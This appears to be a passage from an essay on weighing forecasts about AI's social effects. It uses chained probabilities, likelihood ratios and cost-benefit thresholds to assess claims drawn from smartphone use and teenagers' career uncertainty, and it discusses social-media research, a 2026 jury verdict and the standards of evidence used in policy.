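People who cite smartphones as a sign that AI products will absorb our lives rarely say what that would look like. One precise version of the claim is that AI products will cut the time adults spend on friends, sport and hobbies by at least a quarter within 20 years, the same outcome as in the earlier worked example. This would happen because companies design AI products to hold attention, as they design apps today.

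The probabilities in this table are rough judgements, for illustration only. Each one assumes that everything above it is true.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a large part of their free time on phones | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attention-holding design causes this, at the expense of friends, sport and hobbies | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The effect holds for a whole society | 0.6 | 0.27 |
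| The cause still operates after advanced AI, strongly enough to produce the outcome | 0.3 | 0.08 |

Few people would dispute that phones take up a lot of time. Haidt and Rausch cite a poll in which American teenagers averaged nearly five hours a day on social media, about two of them on YouTube. In another survey, a quarter of 13- and 14-year-olds spent seven hours or more. Teenagers estimate their screen time badly, and adults may use their phones less, but even half as many hours would be a lot.

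It is much less certain that design is the cause and that friends and hobbies lose out. Haidt and Rausch quote internal research in which TikTok users said that managing their time on the app was especially hard, and that overuse made them lose sleep and miss deadlines. But people also open an app because their friends are on it. When Allcott's team paid people to leave Facebook, the participants spent some of the freed time watching television alone, so Facebook had partly displaced television.

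If design does draw people away from their friends, the effect on a society could well be larger, because someone whose friends are all at home on their phones has less reason to go out. Haidt and Rausch note that time with friends was already falling rapidly before Covid-19. But the losses could be confined to a minority of heavy users.

The biggest doubt is whether the cause will carry over to advanced AI. A major reason people stay on TikTok is that their friends use it, but an AI companion can fill an evening whether or not the user's friends have one. The companies' incentives may differ too. Showing one more video costs a platform very little and may bring in more advertising money, but every reply from an AI system uses computing power. A company that charges a flat monthly fee therefore makes more from a subscriber who uses the product lightly, as long as he keeps paying. Advertising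 or much cheaper computing would restore the incentive to increase use. More free time could also leave room for both AI products and friends.

The claim meets some of the standards fairly well. Heavy phone use is easy to observe, and trials, surveys and a natural experiment provide evidence about social media's effects, though mostly on people's mood rather than on how they spend their time. Writers who make the claim usually do worse on the other standards, because they seldom list comparison cases in advance or say how AI companies will earn money. It would be fair to say that phone use may be an early sign of how some AI products will compete for people's time, but that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

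A writer who wants to say more could commit to a prediction. In the French trial, people who talked to an AI every day saw less of their friends. Based on this, she might predict that a six-month trial of AI companions, finished by the end of 2029, will find that people with a companion spend at least 10% less time with friends than a control group. If both groups spend the same amount of time with friends, she should lower her confidence a good deal.

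### What a low product means

The 8% is the chance that the whole argument from phones to AI is sound. The chance that AI products will absorb people's lives is higher, because that could also happen for reasons unrelated to phones. For example, people might find AI companions kinder than their friends. If the outcome has a 15% chance of happening when the argument fails, its overall chance is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15, or about 22%. A low product therefore means that the trend gives the forecast weak support, not that the forecast is wrong.

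Multiplying the probabilities of steps also tends to make the estimate too low. Anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination the following year. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently strong, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. People also hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1, and they overlook other routes to the same result.

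This objection applies to the table above. If each probability were 0.1 higher, the product would double to about 17% (1 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4). If each were 0.1 lower, it would fall to about 3%. The calculation is therefore better for finding the weakest step than for measuring the strength of the whole argument. It helps to check the answer by a method that doesn't rely on a chain of steps.

One such check compares how likely a trend would be if a forecast were true with how likely it would be if the forecast were false. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI products will absorb people's lives. Phones would probably be popular either way, so she puts the chance of today's heavy phone use at 90% if the forecast is true and 75% if it is false. The trend is then 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2 times as likely if the forecast is true. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30,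 which is a probability of 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or about 23%. For her probability to reach 50%, the trend would have to be four times as likely if the forecast is true.

Writers often cite several trends at once. Five independent trends with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise the reader's probability from 20% to about 38%. But phone use, loneliness and falling birth rates may well influence one another, so a reader who treats them as independent will count some evidence more than once.

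The ratio could even be below 1. Heavy phone use has led to lawsuits and age limits, and a society that has already fought over phones may be quicker to restrain AI products.

### Career uncertainty and purpose

No published author seems to argue explicitly that teenagers' career uncertainty shows people will lack purpose after advanced AI. But Schleicher says career uncertainty has reached "crisis levels", and others say people without work may have nothing to live for. The claim judged here was constructed by combining these two ideas, and someone who actually held it might defend it better. It is still worth judging because the ideas fit together so easily that a reader may connect them without noticing.

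A precise version of the claim is that teenagers increasingly cannot picture a career because work offers them less to aim for, that this leaves them with less sense of purpose, and that advanced AI will do the same to most adults within 20 years of its arrival.

There is roughly a 70% chance that more teenagers really have no job in mind. Some of the reported rise could come from students who skip questions, and nobody has published the check that would show how much.

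The supposed cause is much less likely to be right, with a probability of perhaps 0.2. The rise began well before ChatGPT, and the pandemic and longer education explain it at least as plausibly as a feeling that work has less to offer. A survey could test this by asking students why they left the answer blank.

Even if that feeling is the cause, it may not leave a generation with less purpose, so 0.3 seems generous. PISA's question is about a job, and a 15-year-old may be devoted to her band, her religion or her younger brothers and still have no idea what she will do for a living.

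The link would also have to hold in a society where few people need a career, and the probability that it would is perhaps 0.3. Today a teenager without a career plan differs from most of her classmates, and adults keep asking her what she wants to do. She would not stand out if hardly anyone had a career. German researchers found that unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives once they counted as retired, which suggests that standing out in this way matters.

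The product is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1%. Adding 0.1 to every step raises it only to about 4%, so the claim remains unlikely even after allowing for the multiple-stage objection. Comparing the two futures also gives the claim little support. If teenagers would leave the question blank almost as often in a world heading for a future rich in purpose, the ratio might be 1.05, which would move a 20% forecast to about 21%.

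The claim fails nearly all the standards. As stated, it has no date or size, its measure depends on how the OECD treats blank answers, and it has no causal evidence. The figures support only the conclusion that more 15-year-olds than in 2018 fail to name a job they expect to have. Nobody has established why, so that conclusion shouldn't mention AI.

None of this shows that people will find purpose without work. A writer who fears they won't would do better to cite Marienthal than the teenagers, and to explain why retired people generally cope. When the whole village of Marienthal lost its work, the villagers did less with their free time. The writer could also predict that, in surveys up to 2029, young adults who expect AI to take over their intended occupation will report a greater loss of purpose over the following year than similar people who don't.

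### How sure to be before acting

A person can have good reason to act on a forecast they think is unlikely. Suppose a measure's downsides, whether in money, inconvenience or lost freedom, total 1 unit, and it would avert a harm of 10 units if that harm is coming. If the probability of the harm is *p*, the expected benefit is 10 × *p*. The measure is worth taking when this exceeds 1, or when *p* is above 10%. If the measure would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 20%.

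The cause still matters, because it determines which measures would work. In the example above, AI products had a 22% chance of absorbing people's lives, and 8 points of that came from the argument about attention-holding design. A measure that protected people whatever the cause would have an expected benefit of 10 × 0.22 = 2.2, more than twice its cost. Suppose the other 14 points come from causes unrelated to that design. A ban on the design would then have an expected benefit of 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, less than its cost.

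Courts also set their standards of proof partly by how harmful a mistake would be. As Haidt and Rausch explain, criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Civil courts only have to decide which side is probably right, because neither kind of mistake is consistently worse. Haidt and Rausch use the civil standard for social media. According to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, they chose a civil trial format because they knew thousands of jury trials were coming.

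Their reasoning leads to a lower bar, because they think that wrongly calling social media safe is much worse than wrongly calling it unsafe. If the first error is ten times as bad, and *p* is the probability that social media is unsafe, a government should act when 10 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*. That puts the threshold at about 9%, compared with 50% under the civil standard. In a note, they acknowledge that parents and legislators often follow the precautionary principle, under which credible evidence of possible harm is enough. A reader could therefore support an age limit despite finding their evidence unconvincing, or accept the evidence but oppose the limit because she thinks they underestimate what children would lose.

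In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a "substantial factor" in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies appealed.

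The verdict is about one person, and a "substantial factor" need not be the only one. The case therefore adds very little to the evidence about a generation, and even less to the evidence about AI. It may have more effect on what AI companies build. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, and if companies have to pay damages for designs that hook children, AI developers have a reason to avoid them. Social media would then be a worse guide to the effects of AI.

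The *World Happiness Report* edited by Helliwell and colleagues also includes Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski's chapter *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026). It compares advice on social media and teenagers from three American bodies: the American Psychological Association, the National Academies of Sciences and the Surgeon General. Of the 617 different journal articles the three bodies cited, only four appeared in the advice of all three. Some citations did not support the claims attached to them. For example, the American Psychological Association wrote that endless scrolling is particularly risky for young people, and cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that reached no conclusions about social media.

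Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also found that only 17% of the articles about social media used methods that could plausibly show cause and effect. That figure probably understates the causal evidence, because it can hardly include many of the collection's 127 reviews, some of which combine experiments. The 17% comes to 59 articles, slightly fewer than the collection's 62 single experiments.

The National Academies and the Surgeon General disagree less than they seem to. The National Academies found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and cautioned against strict age limits. The Surgeon General found too little evidence to conclude that social media is sufficiently safe, and called for tighter limits. Both statements about the evidence can be true. The two differ mainly over whether the people who want to restrict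 a product must show that it is harmful or the people who sell it must show that it is safe. Governments will face the same choice over AI companions, and more trials alone will not settle it.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments have to act on incomplete knowledge, but they want official advice to describe that knowledge honestly. They recommend, among other things, that authors discuss contrary evidence, match their language to their confidence and state what evidence would change their conclusions. Przybylski is a party to the dispute over screens, as are Haidt and Rausch, but these rules would apply equally to his own side.

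They also point out that identifying a problem doesn't justify any particular remedy. For example, a parent who is certain that social media harms children could still doubt the value of Australia's age limit, because more than 85% of the under-16s in one survey were still using social media after the law took effect. Some experts also warn that strict age limits could hurt young people who benefit from contact online.

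Demands for better evidence can go too far as well. Benzian, Fox and Naidoo (2026), in *Paralysis in public health and policy*, argue that evidence is increasingly used as an excuse to put off decisions. They want health systems to act early, learn from the results and adapt. Hill took a similar view, saying that incomplete science does not give us "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have" (quoted in Rosner, 2015).

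These positions are compatible. An official can describe the evidence as weak and still act on it, if the measure imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. Waiting makes sense when a study could soon change the decision and little harm is likely in the meantime. It might be reasonable to wait three years for a good trial before banning AI companions for adults, but the same wait would be harder to justify before requiring companies to share usage data with researchers, because that is much less of a burden and would help show which side is right.
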